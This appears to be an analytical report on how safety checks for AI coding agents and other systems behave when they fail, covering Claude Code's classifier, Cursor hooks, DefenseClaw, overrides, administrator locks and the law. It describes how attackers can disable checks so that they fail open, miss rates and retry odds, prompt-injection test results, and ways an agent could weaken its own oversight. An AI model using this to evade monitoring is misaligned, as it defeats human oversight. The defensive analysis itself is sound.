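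The reports also describe decisions after the outcome is known. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, notes that Cloudflare's report doesn't describe how risky the change seemed beforehand. The post suggests that engineers probably considered it routine. If so, a rule to take extra care with risky changes wouldn't have helped, because nobody would have applied it to this one.

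The public record is even thinner for AI agents. Anthropic documents an error message that appears when the model behind auto mode's safety check is unavailable, so it expects such failures. But a status entry may not show whether a check caused an outage. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6173* (2026) records 71 minutes on 4 August 2026 when some people couldn't log in to Claude or Claude Code and some requests to the models failed. The entry gives no cause, and either a fault in the login check or an overloaded server could explain it.

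## What products do by default when a check is unavailable

Product documentation records what vendors chose in advance, whereas postmortems record what companies promise after a check has broken. A vendor that makes a check fail open, so that work continues without it, expects customers to mind lost work more than a missed inspection, while one that makes it fail closed expects them to accept some downtime. Many customers presumably never change the setting, so the vendor's default becomes their policy. Documentation doesn't show how many customers overrode a default, but it is good evidence of what designers thought customers would tolerate.

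### Browsers, logins and clusters

When someone steals the private key for a website's certificate, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it. For years, browsers checked with the issuer whether a certificate was still valid, and most accepted it if they got no response. Issuers' servers sometimes went down, and hotel Wi-Fi often blocked the check until the user logged in. A browser that refused to open sites whenever the check failed would have seemed broken to users.

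In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explained the flaw. An attacker using a stolen certificate has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can usually block the request to the issuer as well. The check therefore worked except during an attack, and Langley compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome stopped making these requests by default and began using a list of revoked certificates that Google sends to the browser. Chrome can check the list without contacting anyone, so blocking one request no longer helps the attacker, although the list covers only some revocations.

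Duo sells the second step of a two-factor login, such as approving a notification on a phone. In March 2022 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory about Russian state-sponsored intruders who had broken into a non-governmental organisation. Once they had administrator rights, the intruders stopped the organisation's login software from reaching Duo's server. Duo's default on Windows was to fail open, so a password alone was then enough to log in. The agencies warned that other companies' products could fail in the same way, and urged organisations to review their settings. The default was meant to let administrators log in during a network fault so they could repair it.

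Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, lets customers require a separate service to approve changes to a cluster, such as starting a new program. If that service doesn't answer, the setting "Fail" rejects the change and "Ignore" accepts it. The test version of this feature defaulted to "Ignore", but the stable version, released in 2019, defaults to "Fail". With "Fail", if the approval service runs inside the cluster and crashes, the cluster may refuse to restart it because nothing is there to approve the restart. Operators avoid this by exempting the part of the cluster where the service runs.

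### When an attacker chooses the moment

A fail-open check lets actions through when it is down. If its recall is *r* while it works, and *q* is the chance that it is down when a dangerous action arrives, it stops *r* × (1 − *q*) of dangerous actions. With a recall of 83% and accidental outages 0.1% of the time, it stops 82.9%, so failing open lets through very few extra dangerous actions. But an attacker who can bring the check down first raises *q* to 1, and the check then stops none of that attacker's actions, however accurate it is. A good uptime record is weak evidence that the check would stay up under attack, because it mostly covers days when nobody was trying to break it.

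Heavy traffic can cause some products to stop checking. Check Point's *setup behavior upon failure* describes a website firewall that lets traffic through unchecked if its processor load stays above 85% for 30 seconds, and resumes checking once the load has stayed below 60% for 30 seconds. This keeps an online shop available on its busiest day, but outsiders may also be able to stop the checks by creating heavy traffic.

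If the check fails closed, an attacker who breaks it causes an outage but gains no access. For a login or a database, an outage is usually better than unauthorized access. But if an operator responds to the outage by turning on bypass mode, the attacker gains access.

### Security add-ons for agents

Cisco's DefenseClaw is a separate program that inspects what agents such as Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are about to do. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes one setting for when the agent can't reach the checker and another for when the checker returns a malformed answer. By default, both settings fail open, which means the action goes ahead with a warning.

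If the checker is unreachable because it is restarting, Cisco argues, stopping a developer's tool is "worse UX than a brief observability gap". That understates the loss, since DefenseClaw can block actions as well as record them. Cisco says malformed answers probably come from a misconfiguration that the operator should hear about loudly, and that blocking makes the problem impossible to ignore. This reasoning seems to support failing closed, but the default is to fail open. Cisco's *Defaults* says this is because one bad answer shouldn't take the agent down. More generally, Cisco would rather have customers opt into strictness than "have an upgrade silently start blocking" their traffic. Human approval and review by a language model are also off until the customer asks for them.

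Cisco recommends allowing actions both when the checker is unreachable and when its answers are malformed on developers' laptops, on machines that build software automatically, and in ordinary production systems that serve one customer. For strict production systems, it recommends blocking on malformed answers but still allowing actions when the checker is unreachable. It recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated systems shared by several customers. The recommendation for strict production systems makes sense for accidents, because a restarting checker may be unreachable for only seconds, while a misconfigured one sends malformed answers until someone fixes it. It is weak against an attacker, who can probably cut off a checker more easily than make it send malformed answers.

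The settings are also easy to misread. The one for an unreachable checker comes from the terminal session that starts the agent, so it depends on who launches the agent. Another variable overrides, for a single session, the company's policy on malformed answers. Older installations may still contain a `fail_mode` field set to "closed", which has no effect on the blocking scripts. An administrator who sees it could mistake a fail-open system for a fail-closed one.

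Some agents may not be able to block at all when the checker is unreachable. The table in Cisco's *Capability Matrix* marks Hermes, Windsurf and GitHub's Copilot CLI as lacking this ability, but the text below it lists Copilot CLI among the agents that have it. A customer who depends on this ability would have to test it.

A version of DefenseClaw for OpenClaw is even more lenient. According to ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security*, it starts in a mode that only logs threats, and it checks once a minute whether the checker is running. By default, it looks for the checker on the same machine as the agent. An agent with enough access to that machine could accidentally shut the checker down, for instance while clearing old processes, and might take several more actions before a warning appeared.

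A vendor's customers may get a different default from each integration, as with Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, which a developer publishes independently of Palo Alto, describes a plugin that connects the service to OpenClaw and fails closed. If a scan fails, the plugin blocks the action or replaces the agent's reply with an apology. If the scan of an incoming message fails, the plugin can record a critical finding, which causes a later step to block sensitive tools and file changes.

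The plugin also does not allow failing closed in a mode where the model decides whether to request a scan. If the model skips the scan during an outage, no scan fails, so nothing triggers the block. A check can therefore fail closed only if something other than the agent makes sure it runs.

The same developer chose the opposite default when connecting Prisma AIRS to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The configuration in cdot65's *cursor hooks api* fails open, so it lets messages through when they can't be scanned. It checks the user's prompts and the agent's replies but not the agent's commands, so a missed scan may matter less. However, the OpenClaw plugin blocks unscanned messages too.

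### Customers' own scripts

Cursor, Claude Code and Codex let customers write hooks, small programs that run at set points in an agent's work and can block an action. Agentic Software Engineering's guide *Hooks* used to recommend monitoring agents' traffic from outside. It now favours hooks because outside monitors can't detect an agent reading and editing local files. More of a company's protection may therefore depend on what happens when a hook fails.

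In most cases the action goes ahead. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, this is the default if a hook crashes, takes too long or returns something unreadable, and the customer has to set `failClosed` to change it. Crush, a coding agent from the company Charm, gives a hook 30 seconds by default and then treats it as having "no opinion". In Claude Code, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2. Anthropic documented in July 2025 that other error codes let execution continue. Programs that crash commonly exit with code 1, so a broken check looked the same as a harmless error. Newer versions let the customer choose to block the action instead.

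Users on Cursor's forum have complained both about failed checks that let actions through and about failed checks that block them. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user found that a hook meant to stop the agent from publishing code had allowed it because the hook returned a malformed answer. Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied, agreeing that for security hooks "fail-open behavior is the wrong default". In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user complained in May 2026 that Cursor had started blocking actions when a hook returned an empty answer, and wanted the old behaviour back. Another user, who had chosen to fail closed, reported in *Agent Shell hard-locks* that the agent could not run commands when Cursor failed to start the hook. The fault often cleared by itself after a few minutes.

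A script can also fail open inside a product that would have failed closed. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, Cursor on Windows was adding an invisible character to the data it sent to a customer's hook. The hook couldn't read the data, and its error handler returned "allow". Because this was a valid response, Cursor's `failClosed` setting was not triggered. The customer's manual test had worked because it didn't include the extra character.

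Four forum threads suggest why one default for all hooks is awkward, though they can't show how common these problems are. Cursor's customers use hooks to tidy up code and collect statistics as well as to guard databases, and few would want a broken formatting script to stop the agent. Cursor could separate these uses by making hooks fail closed only if they can deny an action.

### Claude Code without a verdict

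Anthropic made its classifier fail closed, but exempted much of the agent's routine work. According to Anthropic's *Error reference* in May 2026, reads, searches and edits inside the working directory continue during a failure because they never go to the classifier. Shell commands made up more than 45% of actions in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, and some of those only read files. A classifier outage might therefore stop somewhat less than half of an agent's actions, which would make failing closed much less disruptive than in the break-even example, where it stopped everything.

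For the other actions, the response depends on the fault and on whether anyone is there, as Anthropic documented in November 2026:

| Fault | Someone is present | Nobody is present |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier overloaded or unreachable, or its answer unreadable | The action doesn't run, and Claude usually tries again | The same |
| A separate safety filter rejects the classifier's request | The action doesn't run, but the user can change modes and approve it | The action doesn't run, and the work normally continues |
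| Conversation too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | The user gets a permission prompt | The action doesn't run, and the work continues |
| Ten responses in a row without a verdict from Anthropic's server | Claude stops and shows a warning | The run ends with an error |

The last row applies only when Anthropic's server reviews the actions. In that setup, actions are also refused when the conversation is too long, even if a user is present. In other setups, Claude Code makes its own requests to the classifier.

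In the second row, the safety filter looks for forbidden content anywhere in the conversation, so something the user pasted an hour earlier can stop the classifier from judging a harmless command, and retrying doesn't help. Earlier versions gave Claude the same message as for a real block and counted the refusal towards the limit on repeated blocks. Claude is now told that the action hasn't been judged unsafe and that it should move on to other work.

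Some faults last until a person repairs them. When an Amazon cloud customer's account has no access to the classifier's model, every checked action is refused. Before a fix in 2026, an expired login also caused every checked action to be refused until Claude Code renewed the login. The break-even rule predicts that people will look for a bypass in these conditions.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks for a substitute classifier model if the default one is unavailable when a session begins. It then keeps the same model for the whole session, so it won't switch to a substitute if the classifier goes down partway through.

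Shortening a long conversation restores the check but can weaken it. Users can tell Claude "don't push" or ask it to wait before deploying, and the classifier treats such instructions as a reason to block those actions. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check and keeps no separate list of these instructions, so a restriction may be lost if Claude Code removes the original message while shortening the conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

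Claude Code fails open in one place. When an agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, the classifier reviews the second agent's history before its results come back. If the safety filter blocks that review, the first agent still receives the results, marked as unreviewed and untrustworthy. The second agent's actions each went through the normal checks as they happened, so the skipped review was a backup check.

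Some companies route Claude Code through a gateway that caps what employees spend. If the gateway can't read its spending records, it fails closed, blocking the request as a precaution. After the 2025 outage, Google promised that its quota checks would instead let requests through.

### Unattended runs that carry on

Anthropic has changed how Claude Code handles repeated blocks in unattended runs. In March 2026, it wrote that reaching the usual limit, such as three blocks in a row, would end the run. It described the limit as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pursuing something the user wouldn't want. By September, according to its documentation, Claude Code instead refused the action and Claude kept working.

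The handling of overlong conversations changed in the same way. In May, they ended the run, because a conversation "only grows" and retrying could not succeed. Anthropic's Chinese documentation still described that behaviour in July. By November, the action failed but the run continued. In both cases, the designers seem to have decided that customers would rather find an overnight job partly done than find that it had stopped.

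The check still fails closed, since no refused action runs. But an agent that can continue after any number of blocks has unlimited attempts. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding within three attempts and an 84% chance within ten. The real figures are probably lower, because the classifier's input includes the earlier attempts and it would often block a similar command for the same reason. Ending the run after three blocks set a firmer limit on attempts, but a few false positives could end a job.

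When Anthropic's server reviews the actions, Claude Code has made the opposite change for missing verdicts. Earlier versions refused each action without a verdict but let the agent continue indefinitely, while current versions stop after ten responses without one. An agent whose actions keep getting blocked may still find a safer way to finish, but if the classifier is down, continuing only wastes time and computing on commands that won't run.

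### Matching the default to the stakes

| Product | Default when the check gives no answer | What the check protects |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, online revocation requests | Allow | Passwords and other data sent to a website |
| Duo on Windows, at the time of the attack | Allow | Logins, including administrators' |
| Kubernetes approval service | Block | Changes to a cluster |
| DefenseClaw | Allow | Whatever the agent can reach |
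| Prisma AIRS plugin for OpenClaw | Block | Whatever the agent can reach |
| Cursor, customer's hook | Allow | Anything from code style to a database |
| Claude Code's classifier | Block, or sometimes ask | Whatever the agent can reach, apart from routine reads and edits |

Responsibility for repairs may explain these defaults better than the stakes do. Anthropic can fix its own classifier, but Cursor can't fix a customer's script and would still get the complaints if a broken one stopped the agent. MITRE's catalogue likewise attributes failing open partly to a wish to keep support costs down. The stakes are a poor explanation because Duo failed open even though it guarded administrators' logins, and three products that all protect whatever an agent can reach have different defaults.

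The break-even example shows how the best default could change with the stakes. Keep its values of $20 for a wrong block and $0.20 for a permission prompt, and suppose that the person answering prompts stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. During an accidental outage, the average cost per action is:

| Harm from one dangerous action | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
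| $5,000 | $0.25 | $0.42 | $20 |
| $50,000 | $2.50 | $2.36 | $20 |
| $500,000 | $25 | $21.80 | $20 |

Each default is cheapest in one row of the table. If nobody is present to ask, allowing the action remains cheaper until the harm reaches $400,000. These thresholds fall if an attacker caused the outage.

By this reasoning, Cisco's advice to fail open on laptops is reasonable for ordinary, low-risk work. It is harder to defend for build machines, which often hold the credentials for releasing a company's software, and where a warning may go to a log nobody reads. For the middle row, the least burdensome option is to ask the user for approval, but Cisco's settings only allow or block actions when the checker is down, although four of the nine agents in its matrix can show an approval prompt.

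## Designs that operators leave switched on

Checks mostly handle routine work, so whether operators keep one depends mainly on how much it disrupts that work. Designers can make a check more tolerable by reducing its mistakes, making each one easier to recover from, or checking fewer actions. They can also let people bypass it in limited cases, or take the decision away from the person whose work it blocks. Vendors have measured the accuracy of some of these designs, but no published trial appears to have given operators different designs and counted who switched them off. The evidence on which designs operators keep comes mostly from other fields and from a handful of customers.

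### Fewer wrong blocks

Claude Code's classifier reduces wrong blocks by judging suspicious actions twice. First, a model reads the developer's messages and the agent's commands and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs at once. If the model flags an action, it rereads the same material and reasons through the case before making a final decision. Anthropic explains that only the closing instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

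| Out of every 1,000 | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 85 | 4 |
| Real dangerous actions missed | 66 | 170 |
| Simulated data thefts missed | 18 | 57 |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first stage flagged, so adding it can reduce wrong blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It can also add misses by clearing dangerous actions. By Anthropic's figures, it clears about 95% of the harmless actions it receives and 11% of the dangerous ones.

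That looks like a good trade, but the 11% is uncertain. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR", which does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

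Anthropic also tested a version that read only the agent's commands and not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so they would probably have switched it off quickly.

A typical session in Baumann and colleagues' data contained about 50 shell commands. If the classifier checked all of them, the first stage alone would wrongly block about four per session, while the two stages together would wrongly block one every five sessions. Anthropic has measured this improvement in accuracy, but the idea that it keeps people from switching the classifier off is an inference. It is supported mainly by Google's experience with code warnings, where engineers lost confidence in a tool because its warnings were too often useless.

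### Cheaper wrong blocks

A wrong block disrupts work less if the agent can handle it without human help, so Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in most sessions now gets only a fixed phrase, "Blocked by classifier", instead of a written explanation. This may make it harder for the agent to argue against the block, but it gives the agent less help in choosing an alternative.

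Permission prompts still return after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. With a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing harmless work would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 checked actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000, far more than most sessions contain. Retries can therefore spare people interruptions only if the classifier is fairly accurate.

The limit of three is easier to reach because wrong blocks tend to come in clusters. If the classifier has no information that a storage server belongs to the company, it may block every attempt to upload a file there. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks this kind of information.

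When the user approves the action at the prompt, auto mode resumes by itself. Nobody has to remember to switch the check back on, so it isn't left off longer than needed.

The case for this design rests more on argument than on measurement, since there is little direct evidence of how often retries succeed. Anthropic says the agent "usually finds an alternative path" but gives no figure, and OpenAI's count of four successes in seven denials is only illustrative.

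### Fewer checks

An action that can do little harm may not be worth checking. Claude Code exempts most reads and edits to project files from its classifier's checks, because developers can review those edits and undo them with version control. A few protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, are not exempt. An edit can still prepare something dangerous, such as a script that deletes a database, but the agent has to run the script to do the damage. The classifier then judges both what the agent wrote in the script and the command that starts it.

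Claude Code can replace a long series of prompts about files outside the project with one question. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read such a file, Claude Code asks whether to keep allowing these reads. If the user says no, Claude Code refuses them in later sessions too, and the agent carries on with its other work. In unattended runs, Claude Code allows the reads without asking.

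A sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine, limits what the agent can reach, so most commands no longer need approval. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

Whether this upkeep is worthwhile depends on how many actions the agent takes. Suppose a developer whose time costs $72 an hour spends two hours a month maintaining a sandbox. If the agent takes 20,000 actions a month, the upkeep costs less than one cent per action. At 500 actions a month, it costs $0.29 per action, more than the $0.21 of harm the classifier prevents in the break-even example. Isolation therefore suits heavy users, or companies where one team can maintain a sandbox for everybody.

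It is easy to count the checks that these exemptions remove, but harder to tell whether they lead people to leave the remaining checks on. Google relied on the same idea when it exempted private sites from Chrome's new HTTP warnings. The German studies of machine guards suggest that people may turn off a sandbox entirely if it makes a common task impossible.

### Exceptions that stay narrow

Operators need exceptions, because no vendor can know which of a company's systems are safe to use. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules but keeps narrow ones, like permission to run a particular test command. A narrow rule can still let through a destructive option added to the end of an approved command. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a setting that suspends all allow-rules for shell commands while auto mode is on. This makes the check more complete, but commands that used to run instantly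 have to wait for the classifier.

An operator can also name trusted systems. By default, the classifier treats only the project's folder and the online repositories already connected to it as trusted, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. The operator can describe the company's repositories, domains and storage in ordinary sentences, and the classifier uses these descriptions to decide which systems count as external. Anthropic recommends starting with the company's source-code host and main internal services, which clears up the most common false positives.

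This kind of exception is narrow. Trusting a storage service lets the agent send data there, but doesn't let it delete existing data or use the service's credentials. Claude Code also ignores classifier settings stored inside a project's own folder. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a project with settings that make the classifier trust the attacker's server.

After several blocks, Claude Code offers to use the project's files and the agent's recent commands to draft a list of what to trust. This helps because users are most tempted to write a broad rule at that point. But they have to accept or discard the whole draft, and someone in a hurry could accept a list that is too permissive.

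Operators can also weaken the check by accident when they write custom rules. A list of extra actions to block must include the marker `$defaults` to keep the built-in rules. Without it, a company that meant to add one prohibition would lose the standard ones on production deployments and overwriting shared history. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in effect, but the operator has to think to run it.

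Some permissions expire. When the classifier allows a connection to a website, Claude Code reuses that decision only until new content enters the conversation, because that content might contain an attacker's instructions. Changing the permission mode also cancels all these stored decisions, but written allow-rules stay until somebody deletes them. Chrome's one-week exceptions show that a time limit can reduce interruptions without making a mistake permanent, but the right period for an agent's allow-rules is unknown.

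### Actions that are always refused

For a few actions, a company may want a refusal that nobody can argue with. Claude Code has several kinds of rule, which differ in what can clear a block:

| Rule | What can clear the block |
|---|---|
| Company-wide ban (`permissions.deny` in managed settings) | Nothing, in any mode |
| Unconditional classifier rule (`hard_deny`) | Nothing in auto mode |
| Ordinary classifier rule (`soft_deny`) | A written exception, or a message from the user describing the exact action |
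| Approval rule (`permissions.ask`) | A person at the prompt |

The only built-in unconditional rule covers sending sensitive data outside the company. Under ordinary rules, users can authorise an action if their request is specific enough. Asking the agent to force-push a named branch authorises it to overwrite history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

A company-wide ban has a major advantage over a classifier because it still applies in bypass mode, while a classifier gives no protection when it is off. But a ban matches particular commands, so it can miss one that an agent writes another way. Anthropic gives the example of an approval rule for commands beginning with `git push`, which misses a push written as `git -C <dir> push`. A classifier can recognise both forms, but it sometimes misjudges them.

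Companies have added their own rules. Engineers at Nuro ban recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people because he didn't want Claude communicating on his behalf.

The main evidence for keeping the list short is the Philadelphia trial, where a nearly hard stop delayed treatment that some patients needed. With an agent, every legitimate action that the list blocks gives someone a reason to leave auto mode.

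### Emergency overrides and broken glass

Sometimes a blocked action is both urgent and correct. Many hospitals handle this with "break-glass" access, which lets staff open a restricted patient record in an emergency. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) describes a common version in which the person logs in again and gives a specific reason, and a security or compliance officer tracks each use. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014) reports that Norwegian systems often also made staff repeat the request for each part of the record and ended the access after a time.

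Some Norwegian hospitals also had a lighter exception for legitimate but unforeseen work that the normal access rules did not allow. Hystad reports figures for one month at eight hospitals, taken from Røstad's 2009 doctoral thesis. Staff used emergency access 67 times and the lighter exception 54,096 times. The lighter exception accounted for 17% of all record views.

At six minutes each, the 67 emergency uses would take less than seven hours to review, while the others would take about 5,400 hours, or the full working time of about 34 people. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, had already reached a similar conclusion from one hospital's logs. Exceptions were too common to count as exceptions, and the log was too large and the reasons in it too vague to audit for misuse. Another Norwegian study, cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based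 Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

Repeated use also weakened the safeguards. In a project at Rikshospitalet, an Oslo hospital, a third of the heaviest users of the lighter exception did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Researchers interviewed 17 frequent users. About half called the exception irritating, and the rest said people get used to it. Developers asked to justify every override would probably answer just as carelessly if overrides were common.

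The figures also show that an override can stay rare, as emergency access did at the same eight hospitals, probably because staff had another way to handle ordinary problems. But it is better to need fewer exceptions of either kind. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons suggested changes to the normal rules, and the thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) concluded that those rules should follow the way hospitals care for patients. Likewise, if developers keep overriding the same block on a company server, the operator should add the server to the trusted list.

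Rare overrides can still go wrong, as Australia's national health record shows. The system lets patients restrict who can see their information, and clinicians can override the restriction in an emergency. The national audit office (ANAO) found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Overrides made up only about 0.1% of all access to the system, but the patient had restricted the record in just 8.2% of those cases. In the rest there was nothing to override, which suggests that clinicians misunderstood the feature more often than they abused it.

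The agency running the system asked for a written explanation of every use, but it had no documented procedure for handling the answers. Some clinics never replied. Others gave explanations that suggested a possible breach of the law, and nobody had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

The regulator, the OAIC, later surveyed clinics and pharmacies where the central log showed that staff had used emergency access in 2022. Of those that responded, 65% said their staff had not used it. Only 28% said they made a record of each use, and under 13% reviewed their access logs. Almost half of those with a written policy on keeping records admitted that they didn't keep them. The central system had recorded every use automatically, but few of the managers who could have questioned their staff were checking.

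Software can make the review manageable. In a Norwegian pilot, a program searched 7.3 million record views for unusual patterns and gave 150 of them especially high scores. Managers followed up 29. Hystad doesn't say how many of the 29 turned out to be misuse, so the pilot shows that software can shorten the list but not how much misuse it misses.

Close monitoring can also deter people from doing necessary work. In one Norwegian survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them. An engineer who fears an investigation may hesitate to make an urgent repair.

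The safest override for an agent covers one action. Claude Code lists recent denials and lets the user select one for another attempt, and Codex has a similar feature. The permission ends with that action, so the check stays on for everything else. An outage can block hundreds of actions at once, so it needs a broader override. A company could let the engineer on call suspend the check on one project for 30 minutes. The check would then come back on unless the engineer renewed the request. The software would record who asked, why, and what the agent did in the meantime, and someone outside the team would review the record the next day.

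That design is an inference from hospitals, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital cabinets that dispense medicines electronically, describes nurses often using the override, which skips the pharmacist's check, for non-urgent medicines. Inconveniences such as queues at the cabinet encouraged this. If a normal approval for an agent's action takes an hour and an emergency override takes a minute, many routine actions will go through the override.

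### Locks and the people who hold them

An agent's mistakes mostly hurt the company rather than the developer, so the company may prefer to let an administrator decide whether a check stays on. In Claude Code, administrators do this through company-wide managed settings. One setting removes bypass mode, and another removes auto mode for companies that want people to approve actions themselves. In recent versions, the second setting also applies to sessions already running in auto mode. Earlier versions left those sessions in auto mode until they ended.

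A developer can't delete the company's ordinary classifier rules but can add a personal exception that overrides them. Anthropic warns that the result is "not a hard policy boundary". An administrator who needs a hard boundary has to write a company-wide ban.

An administrator who removes auto mode but leaves bypass mode available can make matters worse, because a developer who can't stand permission prompts is left with only bypass mode, which is more dangerous.

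A strict lock may also push people towards tools the company hasn't approved. A developer could run a different agent on a personal laptop, where the company has no controls or logs. The office studies make this plausible, since employees who couldn't follow the security rules often built their own substitutes. How often this happens with agents is unknown.

People may be less likely to switch oversight off if they have a tolerable alternative. The engineer at Nuro who had built a private approval system shelved it when auto mode became available. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and its engineering manager told Vorwerck that it was a relief. Both examples come from Anthropic's promotional material, but they fit the office interviews, in which some people said they behaved securely because the secure way was easy.

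Designers can also make the weaker option less convenient without forbidding it. Many of Claude Code's shell-command prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so a user who is tired of prompts can get the classifier with one choice. Bypass mode is available only if the user enabled it at the start of the session. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, which hid the option to proceed behind a link, suggests that such details affect what people choose. In Claude Code, unlike in Chrome, the easier option also lets the user carry on working.

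### What the law says about switching off a check

Laws can limit a company's control over whether oversight stays on. The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules, but they cover only systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, intervene and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

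Neither article mentions permission prompts or bypass modes. But if the provider's instructions required human approval for certain actions, a deployer that switched it off would presumably breach Article 26. A breach is less clear if the provider's instructions describe how to use bypass mode.

An ordinary coding agent working on a web shop would usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, but a company could become subject to them by giving the agent a different job. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer that puts someone else's AI system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider.

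The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In 2026 the EU moved the date for most of these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the date for other high-risk systems is August 2028 and that the oversight duties themselves did not change. In *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European Parliament Research also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments, arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has only gained time.

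California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers of such models to publish safety frameworks.

| Law | Who it covers | Bearing on a disabled check | Applies from |
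|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A deployer must follow instructions and provide competent oversight | 2 December 2027 for most; August 2028 for others |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | A developer must follow the framework it has published | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A developer must publish its safety framework | 1 January 2027 |

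None of these three laws contains a general ban on switching off a check. If a large lab had committed in its framework to running a classifier on its internal agents, turning the classifier off could break California's law. A web shop's developer who ran the same agent in bypass mode would normally break none of the three, although data-protection or contract law might apply if customers' records leaked. For most people who run agents, an employer's lock is therefore a more immediate constraint than AI legislation. It is unclear whether the laws will change how companies use their locks, because the relevant parts of two of them have yet to take effect.

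### Can a check be too easy to accept?

People would accept a classifier that never blocked anything, so a low switch-off rate does not prove that a design is safe. A designer who goes too far in lowering that rate could remove most of the protection.

A stricter check protects people only while it is on. Used alone, Claude Code's stricter first stage would catch 93.4% of dangerous actions, compared with 83% for the two stages together. Suppose everybody kept the two-stage version on, but some users responded to the stricter one by turning on bypass mode. If more than about 11% of the work moved to bypass mode, and that work was as risky as the rest, the stricter check would stop fewer dangerous actions overall. Nobody has measured how many people would switch, but 11% doesn't seem far-fetched when the stricter check makes 21 times as many wrong blocks as the two-stage version.

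Anthropic says that auto mode, which relies on a classifier, is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Its experiment with paid testers suggests that few people do, but a company with a small number of very dangerous actions can still have someone check those carefully.

Attackers create a harder problem, because they can keep trying until something works. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, and the miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Retraining or retuning a check can therefore cause new misses even when it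 lowers the overall miss rate.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over an agent. The testers made 720 attempts against each model:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
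| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude results provide little information about the classifier, since the models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex results are more informative. Automatic review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds, but 42 of the 720 attempts still succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate may differ.

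An agent may also try to weaken its own oversight. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to start another agent with its checks off, alter a session's record, or send keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface. These rules cover the methods Anthropic has thought of, and a capable agent might find others.

A classifier works best alongside protections that don't depend on its decisions. If an attacker tricks the classifier into approving a command that deletes the production database, the command will still fail if the agent is in a sandbox with no connection to that database. Gusto, for example, sends its agents' requests to outside tools through a separate service that limits what they can do. The extra layer needs maintenance, but it stays in place whichever permission mode a developer chooses.
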